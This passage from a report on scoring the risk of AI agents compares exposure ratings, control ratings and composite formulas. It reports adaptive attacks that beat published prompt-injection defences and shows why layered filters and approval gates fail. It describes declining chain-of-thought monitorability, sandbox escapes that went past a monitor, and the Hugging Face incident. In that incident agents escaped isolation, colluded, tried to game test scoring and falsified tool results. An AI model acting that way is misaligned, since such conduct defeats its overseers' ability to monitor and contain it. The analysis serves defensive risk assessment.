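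Adversa AI's two documents conflict on how easily execution isolation can be verified. Its report on the 100 agents puts isolation among the least verifiable controls, while its description of the method says that assessors can rate it with high confidence because the architecture can be checked. Both could be partly right if open products are easy to check and closed ones nearly impossible. A buyer who cares about isolation would do better to look at the evidence for the particular product than to rely on either statement.

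Another 37% of agents scored well on logging but poorly on the four factors that prevent or limit harm. Adversa AI also found that 38% complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react. If the email assistant sends a client list to a stranger, the company can use a good log to find out which clients to warn, but only after the list has been sent.

Some controls detect attacks in time but don't stop them. Adversa AI found filters that flag an attack and then let it through. Such a filter would get full credit on a checklist, but Adversa AI tells buyers to treat "detected but not blocked" as a failing grade.

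Compliance certificates are weak evidence of how strong an agent's controls are. Adversa AI found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's scores on the four factors other than monitoring. Certificates mostly cover how the vendor runs its business, such as which employees can see customer data, so a certified vendor can still sell an agent that follows instructions from strangers.

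### Published defences under adaptive attack

The best evidence on resistance comes from researchers who attack defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

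Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which try something, look at the result and adjust. For each defence, they chose the kind of attacker they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the attackers were automated, but the researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked by hand that the attacks scored as successful had beaten the defence.

| Kind of defence | Attack success rate against adaptive attackers |
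|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Training the model on past attacks | 96% for MetaSecAlign, 100% for StruQ and Circuit Breakers |
| A separate detector | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks the attacker doesn't know about | 95% for MELON, above 80% for Data Sentinel |

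Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. A low rate against known attacks is therefore almost no guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who adapts. MELON's figure is for an attacker who knows how the defence works, but attackers without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time, so secrecy helped only somewhat.

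These percentages come from long searches by attackers who had large computing budgets and could sometimes see a detector's suspicion score for each attempt, so they are not the chance that one malicious email gets through. A stranger emailing the company's assistant usually gets no such feedback. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and did not measure the resources this took. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the 12.

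The human results partly address this objection. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search, even though they had only limited information and feedback. But 500 people working on the same problem are a much stronger attacker than most companies will face. The results are most worrying for a filter that many companies use, because one person who finds a way past it can share the method.

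Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks. An assessor could give the detector two ratings, perhaps "strong" against mass-mailed attacks and "weak" against a determined attacker. The company would have to decide which kinds of attack it expects, and one that holds merger documents should probably expect both. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many more legitimate ones.

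Other tests measure how much work an attack takes. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that expert testers needed several hours to find a general way around one model's safety rules, compared with minutes for an earlier generation. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, although the testers could still bypass every system they tried. A defence that takes hours to break is much better than one that takes minutes, because many attackers will give up or choose another target, but it won't stop an attacker who thinks the target is worth a day's work.

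A test can show that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure. If skilled testers get through 5% of the time, the best attacker would get through at least that often, and possibly much more often. An assessor should therefore record who the testers were, what they knew and how long they tried, because a 5% success rate after an afternoon of testing deserves a very different rating from the same rate after a month.

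### When layers fail together

Companies often respond to weak filters by adding more of them. If one filter stops 90% of malicious emails, two such filters seem to leave only 10% of 10%, or 1%. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses an email the first has missed)

If two filters each stop 90% of an attacker's emails, 1% get through both only if the second filter does as well on the emails that beat the first as it does on the others. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 emails and the first filter misses 100. If the filters fail independently, the second misses 10 of those 100, and 1% get through. But those 100 emails have already fooled one filter, so they may be more likely to fool another. If the second filter misses 60 of them, 6% get through, even though it may still stop 90% of the full 1,000. If it misses exactly the same emails as the first, all 100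 get through. Less than 1% can get through if the second filter is especially good at catching what the first misses.

Shared blind spots also limit how much more layers can help. Suppose that 5% of malicious emails are of a kind no filter recognises, that the filters fail independently on the rest, and that each filter misses 10% overall.

| Number of filters | Get through if failures are independent | Get through if 5% beat every filter |
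|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The third filter then adds almost no protection. The filters do even less against an attacker who adapts, because someone who discovers which emails belong to the 5% will send only those, and all of them will get through all three filters.

Real filters probably share blind spots. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, three of which were small language models trained in much the same way, on mixtures of harmless text and known attacks. The adaptive attacks got past every detector, even when several were combined, and the researchers conclude that stacking more detectors does not solve the problem.

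Layers of different kinds should do better. Fooling a filter does not help an attacker get past a rule that blocks sending to outside addresses. Human approval may not be independent of the filter, because, as Adversa AI points out, the agent asking for approval often decides what evidence the approver sees. A malicious email that has taken over the assistant could make it describe the stolen client list as "the document you requested", and so get past both the filter and the approver. Showing the approver the actual recipient and attachment, taken directly from the mail system, would restore much of the independence.

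An assessor can measure the overlap by testing the second layer on the attacks that got past the first. Multiplying two vendors' published rates assumes no overlap, and the vendors usually haven't tested their products together.

### Stronger models can weaken the controls around them

A control can become weaker when the company replaces the model behind an agent, even if the control itself stays the same. This is clearest with monitors, the AI systems that many companies now use to read another system's actions and the reasoning it writes down while working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

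In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's December 2026 report on its tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same results for a wider audience.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only if the agent writes that reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study of AI models, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving certain things out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep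 this up over tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often models do this without being told to.

In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards off, refused to take part in 64% of all rounds. Counting those refusals, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of rounds (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring therefore still helps, but a company that tested its monitor with an older model could be relying on a badly outdated figure.

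OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) explains part of the change. Models that are better at predicting text after the first stage of training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and error can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls measures of both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

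A stronger model can therefore lower control strength while raising exposure. An assessor who updates only the exposure rating after a model upgrade will then underestimate the risk. An upgrade can also strengthen controls. The newer models in the British jailbreak tests were harder to break than the older ones, and a better model might recognise more malicious emails by itself. The company can't know which effect is larger without retesting its controls with the new model, and the record of each test should include the model's name.

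### Isolation in the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 of these agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that each agent was in a separate sandbox and that 700 of them joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored so that they could cheat.

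Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between the agents, but that they obtained both by exploiting the company's research infrastructure. On paper, separate sandboxes without internet access look much like AIRQ's top level for execution isolation. The sandboxes existed, but they did not cover the infrastructure the agents shared. Counting 1,200 sandboxes as 1,200 independent barriers would be the same mistake as with the filters, because one weakness in a shared component was enough to connect them.

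Monitoring did not make up for this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI itself says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The agents also interfered with the evidence by deliberately falsifying tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, although those cases were easy to spot and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original records.

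The investigation's agreed scope covered what the agents did and why, but not how effective the safeguards were, so it does not rate OpenAI's controls. It also concerns an unusual setting, in which a laboratory was testing the hacking abilities of very capable models, and an ordinary company's email assistant is unlikely to organise a thousand copies of itself.

OpenAI plans to restrict internet access, isolate its sandboxes better, respond faster to incidents and invest more in monitoring agents' written reasoning. The long-term value of this monitoring is doubtful if OpenAI's November study is right that it will get harder. Better isolation doesn't rely on what agents write down, but agents could still defeat it by finding another flaw. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar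 incidents as agents become more capable.

An assessor can find many of the components that sandboxes share by reading configuration files. Testing whether agents can exploit those components requires testers at least as capable as the agents. If a human tester finds no exploit in a week, that is little evidence of what 1,200 agents working together could find.

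## Restrictions that count as both exposure and control

Most security staff would call a sandbox a control, but it also determines what an agent can reach, which is part of exposure. Read-only permissions and required human approvals are ambiguous in the same way. If the company makes an employee approve every message the email assistant sends, one assessor could write that the assistant can no longer send email alone, so its exposure is lower. Another could write that it still sends email but has an extra control, because an employee checks each message. Both descriptions are accurate, but an assessor who uses both counts the approval requirement twice.

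### Controls inside the exposure scales

Many controls already lower the score on published exposure scales. On AIRQ's blast-radius scale, an agent gets a low score for code execution if it runs code only in a sandbox, and a middling score for autonomous action if it has approval gates. The same sandbox and gates also raise its defence score. Even the attack-surface scale defines a 1 as "Minimal exposure with strong controls in place".

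OWASP's AIVSS rates ten features that can make a software flaw more dangerous in an agent, scoring each 0, 0.5 or 1. Autonomy gets 0 if a human is always in the loop and 0.5 if the agent acts alone only in sandboxes or on non-critical tasks. Tools get 0 if they are read-only. A separate mitigation factor then reduces the total by up to a third, and an assessor can credit the same human approval again there. A company must have validated the measure under realistic conditions to get the full reduction, but it doesn't need that evidence to get a low autonomy score.

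CBRA has a similar overlap. The autonomy questions in the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of the method include whether the system has circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when something goes wrong, and whether sensitive actions need extra approval. The full paper also lowers the autonomy score if the system keeps complete action logs, although a log does not stop an agent from acting alone.

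The overlap matters more in CBRA because the score determines which controls the company needs. The email assistant scored 36 on the three-point scale. If a required approval lowers its autonomy from 2 to 1, the score halves to 18, which might put it in a lower tier. The Cloud Security Alliance wants independent audits of high-risk systems at least once a year, but would accept a periodic management review for a trivial tool. The approval could therefore exempt the company from the audit that would have shown that employees approve everything without reading it. The paper also calls for enforced guardrails and for data showing that controls are in use, which would help if companies collect the data.

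*CORTEX* (2025), another scoring method for AI systems, gives a sandboxed tool a lower value for environmental exposure and uses human oversight to lower a separate value for residual risk. Neither measure counts twice in that part of the method, but an assessor still needs a reason to count sandboxing under exposure and human oversight under residual risk.

### One approval gate in AIRQ

Suppose an agent acts entirely alone, with no way for anyone to approve its actions. AIRQ gives it a 4 for autonomous action and a 0 for action controls. The vendor then adds a proper approval process, which lowers autonomous action to 2. That factor has a weight of 15%, so the blast radius falls by:

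(4 − 2) × 0.15 / 4 × 10 = 0.75

The same approval process also raises action controls from 0 to 2, which adds 2 points to the defence score.

Adversa AI discusses double counting, but only between attack surface and blast radius. Its example is shell access (the ability to run commands on a computer), which counts on both scales because one measures how easily an attacker can reach it and the other measures how much damage it allows. That is reasonable, since these are two different effects. But an approval gate has one main effect, stopping some harmful actions, and AIRQ counts it twice, as less damage and as better defence.

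If employees start approving messages without reading them, the smaller blast radius and the stronger controls disappear together, though a manager who sees both will probably think the agent has two kinds of protection. The exposure rating should show how much damage is possible in that situation, and it can't if the raters assumed that the gate works.

AIRQ's cap for approval gates that a user can easily switch off applies only to action controls. On the blast-radius scale, a careful assessor might call such a gate "optional approval" and give autonomous action a 3, while another might count it as a gate and give autonomous action a 2.

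The email assistant starts with a 3 for autonomous action. A mandatory approval gate lowers its blast radius from 3.0 to about 2.6, which moves it from the edge of AIRQ's low band to well inside it. The gate also raises its defence score from 3 to 5. Yet an employee who approves the wrong message can still release the same files.

The gate could count a third time, because assessors are to consider approval gates under AIRQ's guidance when they score tool execution and orchestration, which are both part of the attack surface. This would make no difference for the email assistant, whose attack surface score is already at the minimum of 4.8 set by the lethal trifecta. How much double counting distorts a composite score depends on the formula.

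### The dispute over inherent risk

Assessors could avoid this problem by rating exposure as if no controls existed. Many FAIR practitioners object that nobody can do this. In *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, Slabotsky describes clients who thought they had estimated risk without any controls but had excluded only some of them. If assessors excluded every control, even job interviews, almost any risk could look high, and they would learn little about the system from the rating.

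The FAIR Institute's *take another look at inherent risk* reports the same objection from a working group and adds another. A typical inherent risk rating combines many possible events, and a typical control rating combines many controls, some of which are irrelevant to some of the events. For instance, employee approval may stop the assistant from sending files to a stranger, but it does nothing about a false summary. A company that compares one overall control rating with one overall exposure rating credits the approval with reducing both risks. This seems a more serious problem than the missing definition, because assessors can solve it only by rating each kind of harm separately.

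People outside the FAIR community have also criticised the term. IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, from South Africa's risk management institute, points out that the international standard ISO 31000 does not define it. IRMSA reserves "inherent" for risk that nobody can eliminate, such as dynamite's tendency to explode. By that definition, the assistant's difficulty in telling instructions from ordinary text would be inherent, but its permission to send email would not, because the company can revoke it.

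FAIR practitioners have proposed several replacements. Slabotsky reports two of them, and the FAIR Institute reports two more. Jack Jones, who created FAIR, suggested all of them except the one in which every attack succeeds.

| What the assessor assumes | For the email assistant | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controls work as they do now | The basic filter is running | Does not show what happens if the filter fails |
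| The event happens, with the worst losses | A stranger gets every file the assistant can read | Ignores how difficult the attack is |
| Every attack succeeds, with the worst losses | Every malicious email works | Someone must still estimate the number of attacks |
| Key controls fail | The filter is off, but passwords still work | Someone must decide which controls are key |

The last of these is probably the most useful for AI deployments, because the assessor only has to name the controls that are off. Causal Capital's *inherent vs residual exposure* (2012) makes a related point in reply to analysts who reject the concept of inherent risk. It agrees that nobody expects every control to fail, but says analysts can model how inherent and residual risk interact without asking staff to imagine such a failure.

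### What a stated baseline leaves open

A baseline is the set of conditions an assessor assumes when rating exposure. AIRQ uses the agent's documented default configuration, and AI developers sometimes use a model with its safeguards switched off. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the authority the company intends the system to have, before counting any deployment controls. A strong control can therefore lower residual risk but never changes the inherent classification. That would prevent the problem in CBRA, where an approval could reduce the controls a company has to apply.

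Stating a baseline answers the objection that inherent risk has no definition, because two assessors who both assume that the filter is off and the passwords work can at least compare their results. But AIRQ states a baseline and still counts approval gates twice. An assessor can use the default configuration to decide which measures to consider, but not to decide whether each one belongs under exposure or controls.

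"Intended authority" has the same gap. The company could say that it intends the assistant to send email, which makes employee approval a control, or to send only email that an employee has approved, which makes approval part of the baseline. The second description lowers the assistant's inherent risk rating without any change to the assistant.

*R-BED* notes that the probability of attempted misuse depends on the system and its controls. If the company switched off its filter and criminals noticed, more of them would attempt misuse. An assessor who estimates the risk without the filter but assumes the current number of attacks will therefore underestimate it.

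FAIR does not require analysts to classify a restriction as either exposure or control. The Open Group, the consortium that publishes the FAIR standard, defines a control as any person, policy, process or technology that could reduce the frequency or size of future losses, and sorts controls by the part of the risk they change. It groups access privileges with measures that make an attack less likely to succeed, so removing the assistant's permission to send email and requiring approval for each message would probably go in the same category.

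This prevents double counting as long as the analyst enters each effect once. But it treats a removed permission the same way as a check that could fail. The Open Group partly makes up for this by labelling a risk "fragile" if attacks are frequent and only one preventive control keeps losses rare. A company that wants separate ratings still has to decide whether each restriction counts under exposure or controls.

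### Three possible rules

One rule is to ask whether the system lacks the ability or is blocked from using it. This follows from the definition of a control, which covers only abilities the system still has. The rule works well for obvious cases, such as a computer with no network connection, but most abilities that software seems to lack are blocked somewhere else. For example, an assistant with read-only access to a mailbox can't send messages because the mail server refuses its requests.

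Whether a restriction counts as exposure or control can also depend on how the assessor describes the ability. If an agent needs approval to send email, the assessor can say that a control blocks its ability to send email, or that it lacks the ability to send email without approval. Adversa AI's minimum score for the lethal trifecta raises the same difficulty. The score applies however good an agent's defences are, yet the same document says that defences can "structurally remove a leg of the trifecta", so at some point a good enough block on outgoing data counts as a missing ability.

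A better rule is to ask whether the restriction would hold if an attacker chose everything the model writes and every tool it uses. In that case, a prompt telling the assistant never to send files outside the company provides no protection. Neither does the filter on incoming email, since the attacker has already got past it. A mail server that refuses to deliver to outside addresses would still stop the assistant from emailing files out of the company.

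Approval gates fall somewhere in between, because the model can't press the approve button but can mislead the employee who does. Whether a sandbox holds depends on the model's capability, because a completely obedient model would look for a way out if instructed to. A weak model would probably stay inside, but OpenAI's agents found ways around their isolation in July 2026. The assessor would therefore have to reassess the sandbox whenever the company changes the model.

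This rule covers only attacks that work through the model. An employee might remove a restriction because it is annoying, so the assessor should also ask who can undo it and how easily. If only an administrator can turn outside sending back on, the restriction is fairly secure. If any employee can do it with two clicks, an attacker can make the assistant write "please enable sending so that I can finish this task" and wait for someone to comply. Ease is a matter of degree, so each company has to decide how hard a restriction must be to undo.

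The last two rules work best together. A restriction should lower the exposure rating only if it would hold against a completely obedient model and nobody who uses the system day to day can lift it. Any other restriction should count as a control, and no restriction should count as both.

When in doubt, it is safer to classify the restriction as a control. If assessors mistake a control for a lack of access, they will probably only read its settings, and nobody will test it. The opposite mistake leads to some unnecessary testing.

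### The rules applied to the email assistant

| Restriction | If the model obeys an attacker | Who can undo it | Count it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt forbids sending files outside | Fails | The attacker, by email | Control |
| Filter on incoming email | Fails | An administrator | Control |
| Employee approves each message | Holds if the employee notices | The employee | Control |
| Sandbox | Depends on the model | An administrator, or a model that escapes | Control |
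| Read-only access to files | Prevents changes, but not theft | An administrator | Lower exposure to tampering |
| No way to send data outside | Holds | An administrator | Lower exposure to theft |

Read-only access shows why the assessor has to consider each kind of harm separately. It stops an attacker from using the assistant to alter a contract, but stealing the contract only requires reading it. If a single exposure score fell because the files were read-only, the company could wrongly conclude that leaks had become less likely.

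If the sandbox counts as a control, the exposure rating must cover what the assistant could reach if it escaped, even though most office assistants will never try. The rating is therefore higher for a sandbox on the server that runs the payroll than for an identical one on a rented machine that holds nothing else. The company can lower its exposure by moving the sandbox to the rented machine, even without strengthening it.

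Under these rules, the approval gate raises the assistant's AIRQ defence score from 3 to 5 and leaves its blast radius at 3.0. Removing every way to send data outside reduces the blast radius to 1 and leaves the defence score at 3. A manager who compared only the defence scores would choose the version with approvals, even though that version can still send the company's files to a stranger.

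## Formulas that combine the two ratings

A composite score accounts for exposure as well as controls, so it should stop a manager from choosing approvals over the safer design. AIRQ's composite does the opposite, because it rates the version of the email assistant that cannot send files to strangers worse than every other version.

### Three tests for a formula

A formula for residual risk should meet three conditions. All else equal, more exposure should never lower the risk, and stronger controls should never raise it. A catastrophic exposure should also stay visible in the result, however strong the controls are.

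The tests on exposure and control strength need little defense, but they can look wrong when one change affects both ratings. An AI monitor that reads every employee's email may catch attacks on the assistant, but it also gives attackers another way to reach that email, so adding this control could raise the company's risk. The formula can account for this if the assessor records the monitor's access as extra exposure.

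The visibility test is more debatable, because a low average risk is correct if the controls stop nearly every attack. But the low number alone doesn't show how much damage a failure would do, as was the case for the payments agent. A formula can pass the test by limiting how far controls can reduce the score, or the assessor can print the exposure rating next to the result.

### Four ways to combine the ratings

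The table applies four methods to the payments agent and the canteen-menu bot, with exposure and controls each rated from 0 to 10.

| Method | Payments agent (exposure 10, controls 9) | Menu bot (exposure 1, controls 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 10 − 9 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Multiplication | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Two-way table | Medium, or whatever the company writes in that cell | Low |
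| Minimum requirement | Allowed only with tested controls | Allowed |

Subtraction assumes that a point of control removes the same amount of risk from every system, which is rarely true. It can also produce scores below zero. With the payments agent's controls, the menu bot would score −8, and a company that added up its scores could use that negative score to cancel out a real risk elsewhere.

Multiplication is more realistic, since a filter that stops 90% of attacks removes 90% of the risk they pose, however large that risk is. If the inputs are real frequencies and sums of money, the product is an expected loss, which is what FAIR estimates. The main weakness of multiplication is that a perfect control rating reduces any exposure to zero.

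A two-way table has a row for each level of exposure and a column for each level of control. The company chooses the combined rating in each cell, so it can ensure that a catastrophic exposure never gets a combined rating of "low". The results are coarse, and a small change in one rating can move a system into a different cell.

MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide to ranking threats against AI agents, first uses a table to combine a threat's severity with its likelihood. A threat of critical severity is rated at least "High", even if an attack is unlikely. The guide then turns the levels into numbers, from 1 for low to 4 for critical, and multiplies by one minus the mitigation's "implementation status", which is 0 for no mitigation, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. A critical threat with a complete mitigation therefore scores 4 × (1 − 1) = 0 and ranks below a low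 threat with no mitigation, which scores 1.

MAESTRO warns that a threat with a score of 0 may still carry residual risk, for example if someone changes the firewall rules that the mitigation depends on. It tells users to assess residual risk separately for stakeholders. But it recommends the multiplied score for automated dashboards, where few people will see the warning. The method also counts current controls twice, because its likelihood scale already assumes they are in place. An untested mitigation counts as partial, which halves the score.

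Minimum requirements don't let one rating make up for another. The same guide says that a company should plan at least one preventive and one detective mitigation for every critical risk, so extra logging can't replace a missing preventive measure. But a company with a hundred passing systems can't use a pass or fail result to decide which to improve first. It could reasonably use minimum requirements to decide what it may deploy and a two-way table to decide what to work on next.

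### AIRQ's composite score

AIRQ combines attack surface (A, from 1 to 10), blast radius (B, from 1 to 10) and defence controls (D, from 0 to 15):

AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Higher scores are better. Adversa AI labels a score of 6 or more "Minimal Risk" and a score below 3 "Critical Risk", with low, medium and high risk in between.

When D is 7, AIRQ's threshold for adequate defence, the top and bottom of the fraction are both A + 5, so the score equals the blast radius. An agent with an attack surface of 8 and a blast radius of 9 then scores 9, which is "Minimal Risk". An agent with an attack surface of 2 and a blast radius of 2 scores 2, which is "Critical Risk". Both agents have the same defence score, but the one with the better label is easier to attack and can do much more damage.

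A larger attack surface lowers the AIRQ score when the defence score is below 7 and raises it when the defence score is above 7. For example, with a blast radius of 5 and a defence score of 14, increasing the attack surface from 2 to 8 raises the AIRQ score from 6.4 to 8.1. A larger blast radius always raises the score, even for an agent with no defences. With a defence score of 0, the agent with an attack surface of 8 and a blast radius of 9 still gets 3.5, or "High Risk". The menu bot, with the minimum of 1 for both, would score at most 1.2 even with perfect defences, so it would stay at "Critical Risk".

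The formula therefore fails the exposure and visibility tests as a measure of residual risk, but it passes the controls test because better defences always improve the score.

Adversa AI presents the score as the "AI Risk Appetite" that an agent supports, rather than as residual risk. This means how much capability an organisation can adopt when the defences match the exposure. By design, the formula penalises agents with reduced capability, even if their defences are good. This makes some sense for a buyer who needs a powerful coding agent, because they have no use for a tool that can't run code and want to know which powerful agents have defences to match.

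The band labels don't fit that explanation. If a 9 means an agent supports a great deal of capability, "Minimal Risk" is the wrong name for it. Adversa AI calls the bands a recommended reading aid, but a manager in a hurry will probably read the label and skip the methodology. Adversa AI adds to the confusion by saying, in its report on the 100 agents, that AIRQ measures how much risk an organisation takes on when it deploys an agent.

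Blast radius is also a poor measure of useful capability. Suppose the company gives its email assistant cloud credentials, server keys and browser profiles that it doesn't need. The assistant gets no better at email, and an attacker can now steal the credentials too. The assistant's blast radius rises from 3.0 to 4.5, but its attack surface stays at the minimum of 4.8 set by the lethal trifecta, even if the assessor adds a point for tool execution. The AIRQ score therefore rises from 2.16 to 3.24, and the label improves from "Critical Risk" to "High Risk".

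Applying the formula to the possible changes to the assistant gives the following results, using AIRQ's own scoring rules for each input.

| Version | Attack surface | Blast radius | Defence | AIRQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.16 |
| Better filter | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4 | 2.37 |
| Employee approves each message | 4.8 | 2.63 | 5 | 2.26 |
| No outside sending | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.76 |

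Removing outside sending prevents the theft and cuts the score by almost two thirds. The approval gate adds more to the defence score than the better filter does, but its overall score is slightly worse because AIRQ also counts the gate as reducing the blast radius. If the gate counted only as a control, the assistant would score 2.58. The second credit worsens the company's score in this formula, whereas counting a control twice normally makes a system look safer than it is.

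Adversa AI's written advice to buyers is to value a small blast radius as much as a long list of controls, which is better guidance than its composite score. A buyer who follows that advice would have to ignore the score and compare the separate ratings.

### AIRQ's quadrants

AIRQ's chart is a two-way table of attack surface and defence controls. The shares below are for the 100 agents that Adversa AI rated.

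| | Attack surface below 5 | Attack surface 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 7 or more | Tight Operators, 33% | Fortified Leaders, 11% |
| Defence below 7 | Humble Providers, 16% | Exposed Giants, 40% |

The chart avoids the worst problem of the composite score, since an agent never moves to a safer-looking box by becoming easier to attack. But blast radius affects only the size of an agent's bubble, not its box, so a "Humble Provider" could have a very large blast radius.

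One of the report's main findings is that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended. That figure depends heavily on where Adversa AI set the attack-surface cutoff, because many agents score between the trifecta minimum of 4.8 and the cutoff of 5. If the minimum applies to all of the 98% that Adversa AI says have the trifecta, at least 31 of the 33 Tight Operators score in that range.

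Lowering the line by 0.2 would turn those 31 into Fortified Leaders and raise the share from 11% to at least 42%. Adversa AI says it derived the lines from its scoring rules and did not fit them to produce a particular spread of agents. Even so, a buyer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a Tight Operator and a Fortified Leader. Adversa AI notes that several infrastructure tools have higher composite scores than most Fortified Leaders and miss the quadrant only because the minimum leaves them just under the line.

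### The claimed benefit of sandboxing

Adversa AI recommends that buyers insist on tested sandboxing. It says that, among agents that execute tools, sandboxing cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and cloud or container isolation by a factor of about 6. It matters where these figures come from, because a company could easily use them in a business case.

Adversa AI does not explain how it derived either number and gives no incident counts to support them. Both numbers probably come from its own scores. If so, they partly reflect the raters' assumptions, because isolation earns up to three defence points, which will tend to make isolated agents look safer.

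The composite formula can't explain the figures by itself, because three extra points for isolation can multiply an agent's AIRQ score by at most 1.86 if nothing else changes. Adversa AI must have used another measure of residual risk or compared agents that also differed in other ways. Agents on established business platforms often have access rules and audit logs as well as isolation, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of all three to the sandbox.

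Real incidents would be a better basis, but there may be too few of the right kind. According to Adversa AI, most confirmed incidents involve the supply chain, such as malicious add-ons and software packages. Most evidence on prompt injection leading to harmful actions comes from laboratories and red teams. Sandboxing is still a sensible requirement because it can limit what a hijacked agent reaches, but the 2.6 figure shouldn't be used to calculate how much money sandboxing will save.

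### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP's AIVSS scores one flaw at a time, while AIRQ scores a whole agent. The version described here is v0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw more dangerous.

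OWASP lists ten such features:

- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
- using information about its surroundings to decide what to do
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that nobody can trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on different identities
- working with other agents
- changing its own code or settings

Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so the factor sum is between 0 and 10. The added points, which OWASP calls the uplift, fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

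Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. The default is 0.97, because OWASP thinks attackers can turn a demonstration against an AI agent into a real attack very quickly. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

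Suppose an agent has a factor sum of 8, and the company can either add strong mitigation or cut the agent's features until the sum is 2. The better choice depends on how severe the flaw is.

| CVSS score of the flaw | No change | Strong mitigation | Factor sum cut to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 8.2 (High) | 5.5 (Medium) | 3.6 (Low) |
| 6.0 | 9.1 (Critical) | 6.1 (Medium) | 6.8 (Medium) |

Cutting features lowers the score more than strong mitigation does for the minor flaw, but less for the more serious one. The two remedies give the same result at a CVSS score of about 5.0. Severity matters because mitigation reduces the whole score, while cutting features reduces only the uplift, and a severe flaw leaves little room for uplift.

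A company shouldn't rely on that switch when it chooses a remedy. The calculation keeps the CVSS score fixed, but removing an agent's tools can lower that score too. OWASP tells assessors to include damage to every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools. If removing tools lowered the CVSS score from 6.0 to 4.0, the AIVSS score would fall to 5.2, and cutting features would again be the better remedy.

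The cut from 8 to 2 is also drastic. An agent that acts on ordinary language and behaves unpredictably already has a factor sum of 2, so the company would have to remove almost everything else that makes the agent useful. With a smaller cut to 6, the minor flaw would score 6.7, which is worse than the 5.5 from strong mitigation.

AIVSS passes the tests on exposure and controls. It nearly passes the one on visibility, because mitigation can lower the score by at most a third (a multiplier of 0.67). OWASP set that limit because it thinks no mitigation can fully remove the risk that an agent's features add. It calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their mitigations work.

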